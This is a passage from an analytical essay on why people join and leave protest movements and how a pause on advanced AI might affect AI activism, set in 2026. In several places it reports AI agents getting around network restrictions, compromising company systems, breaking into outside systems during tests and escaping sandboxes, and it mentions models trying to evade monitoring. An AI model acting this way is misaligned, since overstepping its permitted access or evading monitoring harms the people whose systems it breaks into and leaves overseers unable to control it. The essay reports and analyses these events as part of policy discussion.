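| **Obstacles** | | |
| Burnout or overwork | 14 | 9 |
| Competing responsibilities | 11 | 12 |
| Disagreement with the group's strategy | 3 | 9 |
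| Lack of community | 3 | 8 |
| Conflict between members | 0 | 5 |
| Belief that climate breakdown will happen anyway | 1 | 6 |

Fear had motivated twice as many of those who left as of those who stayed, while anger showed the opposite pattern. This fits Miller and Krosnick's suspicion that threat is better at recruiting people than at keeping them, but the groups were so small that a few different answers would change the result. People who have quit may also remember their motives differently from people who are still involved.

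Castiglione and colleagues stress the belief that the group can make a difference. They combined four themes into a measure of collective efficacy and found that 94 percent of those who stayed had mentioned at least one, compared with 53 percent of those who left. The gap was not statistically significant once they corrected for the number of comparisons. The gap also appears only when the themes are combined, since each theme on its own was at least as common among those who left. The study's counts are also slightly inconsistent. It lists ten former activists who believed in collective action generally, but only nine for the combined measure, which should include all ten.

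*Activist Burnout Among Climate Justice Activists in Austria* cites an estimate that burnout affects 50 to 60 percent of activists in social movements. It may not be the main reason people quit, though, since the activists in California who had stayed mentioned it more often than those who had left. Perhaps those who stay take over the work of those who leave. *Coaching for a Sustainability Transition*, a study of student sustainability groups, found that members who believed in their group's power to bring change reported less burnout. Members who thought their own contribution was important reported more, perhaps because feeling indispensable kept them working until they were exhausted.

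Nearly everyone in the California study valued community, including those who had left, but those who stayed may have been more likely to find it. Former activists more often said that they had lacked a sense of belonging, and only they described conflict between members as an obstacle. Some had also lost faith in politicians. One had spent years helping to elect a local candidate who, once in office, seemed to lose interest in the climate. This activist left partly because of that loss of trust, whereas the antiwar Democrats had left because they trusted the people they elected.

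People's identities can help or hurt a movement, depending on which one they put first. Heaney and Rojas found that people who strongly identified with social movements were more likely to keep protesting, while those who strongly identified with the Democratic Party were less likely to take part at all. When the two loyalties conflicted, people usually sided with the party.

All this evidence is about people who had already chosen to stay or leave, so it can't show what would happen if an organizer changed their beliefs. In an earlier experiment, Castiglione, Brick and colleagues tried to find out by showing participants videos over 12 weeks (*Discovering the psychological building blocks underlying climate action*, 2022). The videos strengthened participants' emotional involvement and their belief that they and the group could make a difference, but did not make them more likely to attend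 activist events. In interviews, participants complained of spending too much time on Zoom, and the researchers suspect that the online format deprived them of the social contact they had wanted.

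## What has mobilized people about AI so far

Protests against advanced AI began only in 2023, and the largest are still far smaller than those the weakened climate movement can organize. People judge the danger mainly from experts' warnings and the behavior of existing systems, and both became much more alarming in 2026. Politicians also began to listen, so it is hard to say whether threat or opportunity led people to protest.

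### From two protesters to about a thousand

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023 to demand a halt to developing the most powerful AI systems. The group held its first British protest that year outside the London office of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. Two people came, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). One of them, Joseph Miller, now directs the British branch.

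In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities in all areas. It called for a ban on developing such systems until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon. The list shows how widely people agreed, but because signing takes less than a minute, it doesn't show how much they would do.

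The first sizable marches came in 2026. In February, more than 300 people walked between the London offices of OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google and Meta, according to Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*. In July, protesters in San Francisco marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Google DeepMind and Anthropic (the maker of Claude). *Photos* (Hunter, 2026) shows them carrying banners that read "AI is not inevitable" and "Stop the AI race". The second slogan is also the name of a campaign group. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) covers a September rally under that name outside a software conference.

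On October 20, people in 50 American cities and campuses joined a walkout to "Freeze AI", according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and labor unions had launched in August, organized the walkout. At one college north of New York City, students from many majors took part (News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026)).

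Three Saturday protests followed. On November 14, demonstrators in San Francisco called for a US-China treaty (Skai.gr, *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI*, 2026). A week later, PauseAI marched through London from near the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, the prime minister's residence (CiudadCCS, *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*). On December 5, two other groups, Pull The Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion, led a march between the same two places. The turnout figure for that march comes from Mills (2026), *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*.

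| Date | Place | Turnout | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London | 2 | An organizer, quoted by Foot |
| February 2026 | London | more than 300 | Anadolu |
| Saturday, July 11 | San Francisco | hundreds | Hunter |
| Thursday, September 17 | San Francisco | about two dozen | Torrez |
| Tuesday, October 20 | San Francisco | about two dozen | KQED |
| Tuesday, October 20 | SUNY Purchase, New York | dozens | News 12 Westchester |
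| Saturday, November 14 | San Francisco | about 150 | Skai.gr |
| Saturday, November 21 | London | hundreds, or about 1,000 | Anadolu; CiudadCCS |
| Saturday, December 5 | London | hundreds | Mills |

The two reports of the November 21 march may be consistent, since "hundreds" could mean 900. But CiudadCCS, a newspaper in Caracas, gives no source for its figure. Mills repeats the figure alongside PauseAI's description of the march as its largest ever, so the number may have come from the organizers.

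Biggs warned that counting events can mislead, and the October walkout shows why. It had fifty sites, but if the San Francisco rally was typical, they drew about 1,200 people in all. Some sites may have been much bigger, but the whole walkout could have been about the size of one London march.

Miller told Foot that the British campaign had grown exponentially even before support surged in September 2026. The London figures are roughly consistent with that earlier growth. Crowds there grew from two people to 300 in about two and a half years, doubling about every four months, which is easy for a group that starts with two. They then grew from 300 to 1,000 between February and November, doubling about every five months even by the higher count. So the surge had not made London's crowds grow any faster than before.

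### Warnings and break-ins

The surge came after a week of frightening statements by people inside the industry. On September 8 Evan Hubinger, who heads a safety testing team at Anthropic, wrote that there was a more than 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives." Two days later Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that AI might kill everyone. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the web page for the October protest, collects these statements under the heading "In their own words".

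According to Foot, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign within days, and members demonstrated at the gates of Downing Street. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) also links that protest to the Anthropic researcher's warning.

Hubinger wrote of the next decade, but Foot reported a 10 percent chance of extinction "by the end of the decade", which was little more than three years away. Some of the people who signed up may therefore have been responding to a nearer danger than the one Hubinger described. The actual danger presumably hadn't changed much that week, but insiders had said publicly how worried they were.

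AI systems had also started to cause trouble outside the laboratory. Anadolu reports that during internal testing in July, AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It reviewed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

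These incidents are the closest AI has come to a Three Mile Island, but they disrupted few people's routines. They probably mattered more as evidence that the warnings were credible. Anthropic's first disclosure came almost six weeks before the surge, and Miller dates the change to Coxon's statement: "Suddenly the message clicks." But an organizer's impression is weak evidence of what moved tens of thousands of strangers, and the last disclosure also came a day after Coxon spoke. People who had ignored the first break-in may have remembered it once an insider told them what it might mean.

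Signing up is also much easier than marching. If 20,000 people joined in September and about 1,000 marched in November, at most about one in twenty of the new supporters marched. In San Francisco, where several of the companies have offices, the September rally attracted about two dozen people nine days after Hubinger's post. It was on a Thursday morning, which must have kept many people away. But the November protest was on a Saturday and still seems to have been smaller than the one in July, which came before most of the alarming news.

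### Extinction and other worries

Many people who protest against AI worry mainly about harms other than extinction. In the summer of 2026, artists and other activists were already organizing over copyright, jobs and creative control (IBTimes UK, *From #AISlop to Parliament*, 2026). Speakers at the Boston walkout planned to raise jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety (NewsRadio 560 WHYN, *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development*, 2026). A sign outside OpenAI that day read "Water For People, Not Data Centers" (KQED). Data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, also use a great deal of electricity, and people living near a planned one face a local threat from a specific site and developer they can oppose.

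The two late marches in London differed in emphasis. All three marchers Anadolu quoted on November 21 talked about extinction or existential risk, and one distinguished that risk from cybersecurity concerns. The march two weeks later was mostly about harms that have already begun. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and environmental damage, never mentions extinction, and invites people to march in climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student groups. Kumar (2026) reports in *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం* that the marchers complained of lost jobs and growing inequality. Some placards, however, read "Stop AI before it stops us".

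The extinction march seems to have been at least as large as the other march. This is a little surprising, because jobs and electricity bills are closer to most people's lives. PauseAI may have had a longer mailing list after September, and some people probably went to both marches.

Opinion polls suggest that fear of extinction from AI is common but shallow. In 2023 polls, around 45 percent of Americans thought AI could cause human extinction, and more than half supported a pause on some kinds of AI development. Yet fewer than 0.5 percent named AI as the most important political issue, and people ranked it as a danger well behind nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics, and only slightly above asteroids. More people seem to worry about work. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71 percent of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, though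 the question is too different from the one about extinction for a direct comparison. All these polls predate the warnings of September 2026, so they can't show whether those warnings made fear of extinction more widespread.

People with either kind of worry don't automatically tell politicians about it. A volunteer who helped found PauseAI's Australian branch spent about six hours writing a first email to a politician, and eventually met a member of the politician's staff, who claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI with the office. The branch now gives newcomers sample emails and offers to send an experienced volunteer to their first meeting, a small example of how an organizational base makes it easier to act.

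An organizer in the same branch estimates that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other AI-related harms or grievances. This is one person's impression, from a country with no leading AI company, but it matches the signs and speeches at the walkout.

If the estimate is right, membership may last longer than commitment to preventing extinction. Suppose a branch has 1,000 members, half worried mainly about extinction and half mainly about jobs or data centers. If the first group stops worrying and four-fifths of its members leave, the branch still has 600 people, whereas it would have only 200 if all 1,000 had been worried mainly about extinction. But 500 of the 600 would care mainly about something else, and they would have a good case for changing the branch's priorities. SANE went through something like this during the Vietnam War.

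The Australian organizers try to prevent this drift by steering conversations with politicians and journalists back to extinction. That keeps the message clear, but it could drive away members who joined for other reasons. Disagreements over strategy seem to have driven away some young climate activists in California in much the same way.

### Fukushima and genetically modified crops

Some supporters of AI protest argue for building small groups early, because a shocking incident mobilizes people only where an organization is ready to use it. They cite the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011. Mass protests against nuclear power followed in Germany, which had a strong environmental movement, but almost nothing happened in many other countries where people had seen the same news.

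The comparison is suggestive, but organization wasn't the only difference. A few months before the accident, the German government had extended the working lives of its reactors, so opponents already had a policy threat to fight. Tens of thousands of people also marched in Tokyo that September, and they had far more reason to be frightened than anyone in Berlin.

Skeptics reply that some large protests arise with hardly any preparation. One remembers little organizing before two protests they joined grew large, one against an American copyright bill and the other against the rebuilding of Stuttgart's main railway station. On this view, a campaign that hasn't grown for many months probably never will, so starting it early gains little. But southern Germany had a long history of environmental protest before anyone objected to the station. The two sides disagree partly about whether a campaign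 needs an organization devoted to its own issue or can use one built for another.

PauseAI's British branch had existed for three years when the warnings of September 2026 brought it tens of thousands of supporters. By contrast, Irreplaceable went from its launch to a walkout at 50 sites in about two months by recruiting existing organizations as partners. Its web page first named 18, including the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United and Public Citizen, and it later named 22. Most existed to work on issues other than AI. McAdam would call this social appropriation. It may explain why the walkout spread so widely but drew so few people at the sites where reporters counted, since leaders can add their organization's name to a list much faster than they can persuade its members to care about a new issue.

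This evidence doesn't show that incidents mobilize people only where an organization exists. Testing that would require comparing cities that had a PauseAI group before September with similar cities that had none. Nor does having an organization guarantee a large turnout after alarming news, since San Francisco had organizers and plenty of such news but drew only two dozen people.

European opposition to genetically modified crops shows that a movement may not need a disaster. Although no accident with a modified crop had caused it, the share of people opposed rose between 1996 and 1999 from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 33 to 51 percent in Britain and from 51 to 81 percent in Greece. Major supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their products, and from 1999 the European Union stopped approving new modified crops for several years.

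The period did include shocks, however. Modified crops reached Europe in March 1996, during the mad cow disease crisis, and scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep the following February. Neither event had anything to do with the crops' safety, but both could make people distrust what scientists and officials told them about food and biology. A scare about one technology can apparently make another seem more dangerous.

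The campaign against modified food doesn't weaken the argument for organizing early, because environmental, consumer, religious and farmers' groups all took part. It also had the features political opportunity theorists look for, since Green parties sat in several governments and individual countries could ban crops that the European Union had approved. There seem to have been no demonstrations of tens of thousands of people in the late 1990s, so the campaign is better evidence that small protests can change policy than that a threat can draw large crowds without a disaster. Shoppers also gave up very little by refusing modified food, whereas many people already find AI useful and may be less willing to give up better versions of it.

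### Why threat and opportunity can't yet be separated

Within two weeks in September 2026, the danger seemed to grow and the prospects for action improved. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill on September 3 to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut endorsed the insiders' warnings on September 9, the day after Hubinger and Coxon spoke out. On September 12, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. Two days later, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, warned of losing control of the future to AI.

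Amodei's statement is evidence for both theories. People learn from it that the head of a leading AI company thinks progress is dangerously fast, which raises the perceived threat. It also suggests that the industry might accept limits and is divided, which Tarrow would call a split among elites. Someone who joined PauseAI the next day could have been more frightened, more hopeful or both, and a count of new members doesn't show which.

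Irreplaceable also appealed to both threat and opportunity. Its page put the warnings next to the supportive senators, and cited the 1982 nuclear freeze march as proof that a million people could make governments step back. Cruz Nichols's first experiment suggests that combining the two appeals may work better than using either alone. If it did here, the turnout can't be attributed to just one of them.

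The November protests in San Francisco and Paris look more like responses to an opportunity. L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA*, the call for the Paris march, gives the coming meeting between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping as the reason for the date. Marchers were to walk from the American embassy to the Chinese one, and organizers planned protests in New York and Washington for the same day. Such an opportunity can explain why people march on a particular Saturday, but not necessarily why they care about the issue. Skai.gr reports that Michaël Trazzi, the founder of Stop the AI Race, told the crowd in San Francisco that AI might soon be intelligent enough to kill everyone there.

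Democrats won both houses of Congress in the American midterm elections of November 3, which gave campaigners another opening. The elections came too late to cause the September surge or the October walkout, though people's hopes of influencing the campaign may have contributed. Candidates of both parties talked about job losses, children's use of chatbots, and utility bills that voters blamed on data centers, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), but extinction was not a focus of the campaign.

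Britain offers a rough comparison, because people there heard the same warnings but had no midterm elections. London's marches grew between February and November, while San Francisco's Saturday protest was probably smaller in November than in July. If the American political opening had been decisive, one would expect the reverse. This is weak evidence against opportunity as the main driver, since a gap between "hundreds" and "about 150" is too little to support any conclusion. Britain also had a political opening. According to CiudadCCS, its government had raised the need for binding controls on the companies with the most powerful models, though it had not yet passed a law.

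A clearer test may come in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress. Many of Irreplaceable's partners are progressive groups, and Democrats largely stopped marching against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan once their own party held power. If American turnout drops while London's holds up, and warnings about AI stay as alarming as they were in the fall, trust in political allies would explain the drop better than a change in the threat. Researchers could learn much more by asking the people who signed up in September how likely they think a catastrophe is and, separately, whether they think protest can prevent it, then recording who is still active a year later.

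## What a pause could do to the perceived danger of AI

No government has yet imposed a pause on advanced AI, so we can only infer how one would affect activism. Three voluntary pauses in 2026 offer some clues. OpenAI stopped its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where the company was running it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It stopped again in September after another escape (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model from November to January.

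Each of these pauses covered one company, which could end it at will. An enforced pause would bind every company within the government's reach, so it would probably reassure people more. The August pause can't have reassured people much, since tens of thousands signed up to PauseAI's British campaign three weeks later, though many of those who signed up may never have heard of the pause.

### Three kinds of pause

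A government could halt large training runs, halt the release of new models, or cap some measured capability. The public would lose different signals of danger in each case.

| Kind of pause | Signals the public would lose | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to large training runs | Escapes during training and, after a delay, new models with surprising abilities | Better algorithms, smaller training runs, chip purchases, secret or foreign runs |
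| Halt to releases | New products, outsiders' tests of new models, accidents among their users | All training and research inside companies, chip purchases, foreign releases |
| Cap on a measured capability | Record scores, and company announcements about them | Progress the measure misses, chip purchases, cheating on the measure, secret or foreign work |

Of the possible kinds of pause, a halt to releases would hide the most AI progress from the public and prevent the least. Companies already keep some of their best models to themselves. Charts that Anthropic published in December 2026 include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above the company's strongest released model, Claude Fable 5.2, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Under a halt to releases, every new model could stay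 hidden in this way, and companies could still use such models to develop better ones.

Users of current AI products might not notice a halt to training. OpenAI's September pause covered training, testing and tool use by its newest models, but ChatGPT kept running as usual (北京商报, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). Anthropic's delay doesn't affect the availability of its current models either (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026).

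A halt to training would also mean fewer escapes, because a model that nobody is training can't break out of its training environment. In that respect, perceived and actual danger would both fall.

Most people weren't following these signals closely to begin with. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) observed that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search. If that is still roughly true, the public depends heavily on insiders to say how dangerous the newest systems are, as it did in September 2026.

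A pause might lower perceived danger mainly by changing what insiders say. During its delay, Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment, or getting AI systems to behave as people intend. A researcher who finally has the time and staff to work on safety has less reason to resign and warn the public. Meyer described a similar shift among arms control experts, who went back to advising officials once negotiations resumed.

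### Two years with training compute frozen

Effective compute is a rough measure of how much progress people could miss during a pause. It is the amount of computation a company uses to train a model, multiplied by how efficiently its algorithms use that computation.

In 2024, researchers at the institute Epoch AI and their colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If a government froze training compute for two years and algorithms kept improving at that rate, effective compute would still double three times, growing about eightfold. The researchers' range of 5 to 14 months per halving implies growth of about 3 to 28 times.

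To compare this with what the public would see, assume that without a pause companies would quadruple their training compute every year, and that a typical company releases a major model every four months.

| Policy for two years | Training compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute | Major releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 16× | 8× | 128× | 6 |
| Training compute frozen | 1× | 8× | 8× | up to 6 |
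| Training compute and releases frozen | 1× | 8× | 8× | 0 |

If the government froze only training compute, each release would have about 1.4 times the effective compute of the previous one, instead of 2.2 times. Six such steps would still increase effective compute about eightfold, but reviewers might find each new model a little disappointing and conclude that AI had stalled. If the government also froze releases, outsiders would see no improvement at all.

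The freeze would still achieve a lot, because it would leave effective compute at a sixteenth of what it would otherwise have been. Capability also generally rises much more slowly than effective compute, so eight times the effective compute does not make a model eight times as capable.

The estimate of eight could be too high or too low. Researchers need computing power to try out new algorithms, so a broad freeze might slow them down. But *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of better training algorithms could come as early as 2027, partly through AI's own contributions.

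The level of the freeze matters too. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. A limit at that level would not have stopped them. Better algorithms also help anyone evading the limit. After two years of progress at the same rate, a secret project would need only an eighth as much computing to match a given model.

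Lifting the freeze could be the most dangerous moment. If companies had kept buying chips during the freeze, the first training run afterward could use 16 times as much compute, which would raise effective compute from 8 to 128 times its original level at once. This jump would come after people had spent two years getting used to small steps. Some supporters of a pause would therefore raise the limit gradually, on a schedule.

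### The proposal to limit capabilities by perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, rather than how much computing goes into models. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman still call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI."

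Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives the word that actually comes next a probability of one in four every time. Its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gives the right word a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2. More generally:

- loss = the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next
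- perplexity = e^loss

Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. A limit on perplexity has a clear advantage over a freeze on compute because it also restricts gains from better pretraining algorithms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator from the AI testing organization METR who prefers a perplexity limit for roughly this reason.

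Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. As it stands, the proposal would lead the public to think AI was under control well before it placed any control on companies.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but gave three objections to using loss as a limit. The first is that it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

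| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. (The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.)

Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game. A developer could train a model so that its loss looks worse while the model stays just as useful. In the example above, suppose the model gives one word in every hundred a probability of one in a million and predicts the other 99 as before. Its perplexity rises from 4 to about 4.5. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan thinks such evasion would cost a company almost nothing.

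The third objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic, where Kaplan works, has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of the recent incidents. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but the objections don't depend on trusting it, and OpenAI's models illustrate the first one.

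An independent estimate suggests how much progress could continue under a cap. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the capability index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52 percent of the progress came from something other than lower perplexity, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent.

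That would add almost 14 points over two years under a cap, nearly the difference between GPT-4o and o1. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' closed models. The estimate could also be too low, since these developers had no cap pushing them to concentrate on the later stages of training. Even so, halving the speed of progress would give safety researchers twice as long to prepare for each new level of capability.

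### How far the comparison with underground testing goes

AI progress could continue outside a perplexity cap, just as nuclear tests continued underground after the 1963 treaty banned them elsewhere. Someone who heard only that officials had announced a cap might think progress had stopped.

The test ban reduced fallout, which was itself harmful, and parents could notice that milk was cleaner. A pause in AI would give them no similar improvement to notice, because perplexity doesn't itself harm anyone. Any relief would have to come from the announcement and from trust in the people making it.

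Underground tests also took place far from the public, whereas companies sell the models they train with reinforcement learning. Millions of people could try o1 and o3 soon after OpenAI trained them. A cap on perplexity would therefore leave this progress very visible unless a government also halted releases.

Moving tests underground made each test less harmful to bystanders. If Kaplan is right about reinforcement learning, a perplexity cap could instead make each new model riskier than an equally capable model built with more pretraining. More models might then misbehave in public, which would keep people worried. The cap might therefore produce less complacency than the test ban did, but partly because it would be a worse policy.

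Inspectors can detect a large underground explosion from far away because it shakes the ground, but a reinforcement learning run produces no comparable signal. Although large data centers are hard to hide, an inspector outside one can't easily tell what kind of training is going on.

### What each position predicts

The earlier inequality, in which people act when p × H exceeds C, helps turn each position into a prediction. Suppose a household expects $100,000 of harm from AI if nobody acts, and thinks its campaign has a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing that harm. Protest is worth $100 and costs $50, so the household takes part. If a pause cuts the expected harm to $20,000, protest is worth only $20, and the household stays home.

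The threat position predicts that protest will fall as perceived danger falls, even if actual danger stays the same. It should fall most under a halt to releases, because people would have little to alarm them. Protest should recover when officials propose ending the pause or when a serious incident occurs.

People who hold the opportunity position emphasize the chance of success. A pause would show that governments can restrain the industry, so new groups might demand more. In the example, though, the campaign's chance of success would have to rise fivefold to make up for the smaller harm. If it only doubled, protest would be worth $40, still less than it costs.

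The opportunity position also predicts that protest will fall later if officials bring campaigners into their committees. Either a rise or a fall in protest could then seem to confirm the position, as with Eisinger's curve. To avoid this, researchers would need to predict beforehand that outsiders will protest more at first while better-connected groups switch to lobbying. The position also implies that halting the training of AI models should affect protest about as much as halting their release, provided that campaigners see both as equally large concessions.

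If threat and opportunity work through organizations, then during a pause, cities with established groups should lose fewer activists than cities where people signed up online after a week of alarming news. The pause might also let people build groups that would later resist a less sympathetic government, as the political opening in El Salvador did.

Meyer's account predicts that activism will decline even among people who are still afraid, as long as institutions seem able to manage the danger. Researchers could distinguish this account from the threat position by surveying the same people before and after a pause, if they also asked about trust in officials.

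The threat position also applies to the people a pause would hurt. Companies and their investors would have a concrete loss to avoid, and Anthropic alone had just raised $81 billion when it announced its delay. These companies and investors could keep lobbying against the pause after most of its supporters had relaxed. Their lobbying may endanger the policy more than public complacency by itself, since complacency matters most when others are actively opposing the policy.

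### Reasons the alarm might continue

A pause would lull everyone only if people judged AI's danger mainly by new models. Existing systems could still cause accidents, help criminals and replace workers, and their use would probably spread. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier and become widely available. People who lose their jobs to these models would not feel much safer because the next one was delayed.

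These harms wouldn't necessarily sustain a campaign about extinction, however, since many AI protesters already care more about other issues.

Some relief would also be justified, because a pause that slowed capabilities while companies improved security and monitoring could lower the actual danger. People would be wrong only if their worry fell by more than the danger did. Nobody can measure the difference precisely, but it should be largest under a pause that stopped releases but not research, and smallest under a broad halt to training with inspectors inside the companies.

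Official action can increase perceived danger. Kennedy's 1961 shelter program was meant to protect Americans but alarmed many of them. The August pause may have had a similar effect, since it reached the public under headlines such as ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Someone who had never worried about AI could have learned from that headline that a system had carried out an attack and that its developer considered the problem serious enough to pause some training.

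Anthropic presented its delay more calmly. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reports that Amodei said the delay was a way for the company to hold itself to a "higher standard of safety", and not a response to any incident. Readers could reasonably find this reassuring, so the stated reason for a pause may affect perceived danger as much as the pause itself. Confirming this would take polls from before and after each announcement.

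The alarm from announcing a pause would probably fade before any reassurance the pause provides. A government can reveal only once that it considers AI dangerous enough to restrain, but each uneventful month afterward may suggest that the restraint is working. If so, a pause would raise perceived danger in its first weeks and lower it later, and campaigners who relied on a poll from the first month would misjudge public opinion in the second year.

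Lifting the pause could bring people back to activism if the pause had become their reference point, but their response would also depend on what they got in return. Ending a halt to releases would bring better products, which many people would welcome. People might not notice the end of a halt to training until new models appeared months later, unless campaigners had warned them of the date.

### Would published measurements help?

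One remedy is to keep publishing what the most capable models can do, including unreleased ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have made a start by publishing their loss curves. But each company measures loss on its own data in its own units, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of the curves. Anyone checking whether two companies were obeying the same limit would need a common test.

Ordinary benchmarks can give false reassurance because scores stop rising once models answer nearly every question correctly. On MMLU, a well-known set of exam questions, GPT-4o scored 88.7 percent in 2024 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent a year later. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, errors in the questions mean that no model can legitimately score much above 93 percent. A newspaper chart of such scores would show progress leveling off even if AI were still improving quickly.

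The Epoch Capabilities Index partly avoids this problem. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index places tests of different difficulty on a common scale and estimates a model's score from the tests it has taken. Developers can therefore add harder tests as models master the old ones. Kaplan suggests tracking such a score together with a model's ability to evade monitoring and the extent to which AI speeds up AI research. Under this proposal, outside auditors based in the companies would check the figures.

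These measures would make it harder to hide progress, but there is little reason to expect numbers alone to make people protest. The Doomsday Clock is much easier to understand than pretraining loss, yet most people ignored it in 2026, when it was closer to midnight than ever. Published measurements would mainly help experts and journalists, who could then warn others. Their warnings may be enough, given how strongly people responded to insiders in September.

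### Review dates and conditions for ending a pause

Fixed review dates for a pause would give campaigners something to prepare for. The antinuclear movement of the 1960s had no such date after the Senate approved the test ban, so no one had to ask whether the treaty had slowed the arms race. Organizers of the November march in Paris used the Trump-Xi meeting as a date to prepare for, but it is unknown whether such dates keep members active between reviews.

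If a pause expires unless legislators renew it, supporters face a threat at every deadline and must win each time. If it continues unless legislators repeal it, opponents must win the vote instead, but supporters have less reason to stay alert. The first arrangement is probably better for the movement and the second for the policy. A law could combine them by keeping the pause in force unless legislators repeal it, while requiring a public review every year.

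Anthropic's delay has a date and a condition, both in simple form. The company will extend the delay if Amodei, its chief executive, is not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026). But this means Anthropic judges its own progress, and outsiders have nothing to check.

More specific conditions could keep a pause from looking like a solution. Suppose a law allowed large training runs to resume only when independent testers caught at least 95 percent of a model's attempts to evade monitoring. If the testers were catching 60 percent a year later, anyone could see that the problem remained. Campaigners would also have a clear next demand, which test ban activists lacked after they won.

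However, such conditions depend on tests that may not be good enough. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, has warned that tests of AI capabilities are not on track to fill the role that governments and companies expect of them. Technical conditions can also shut ordinary citizens out of the debate, as nuclear strategy did in the 1960s. If only a few hundred specialists can tell whether a company has met the standard, everyone else has to decide which specialists to trust.

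### PauseAI's case for a standing movement

PauseAI's organizers argue that a standing movement would make a pause more durable. They expect a crowd that leaders summon now and then for a small task to lose momentum, because its members never help to build anything. They think a lasting movement needs local groups, training and a demand precise enough that supporters would notice if somebody altered it.

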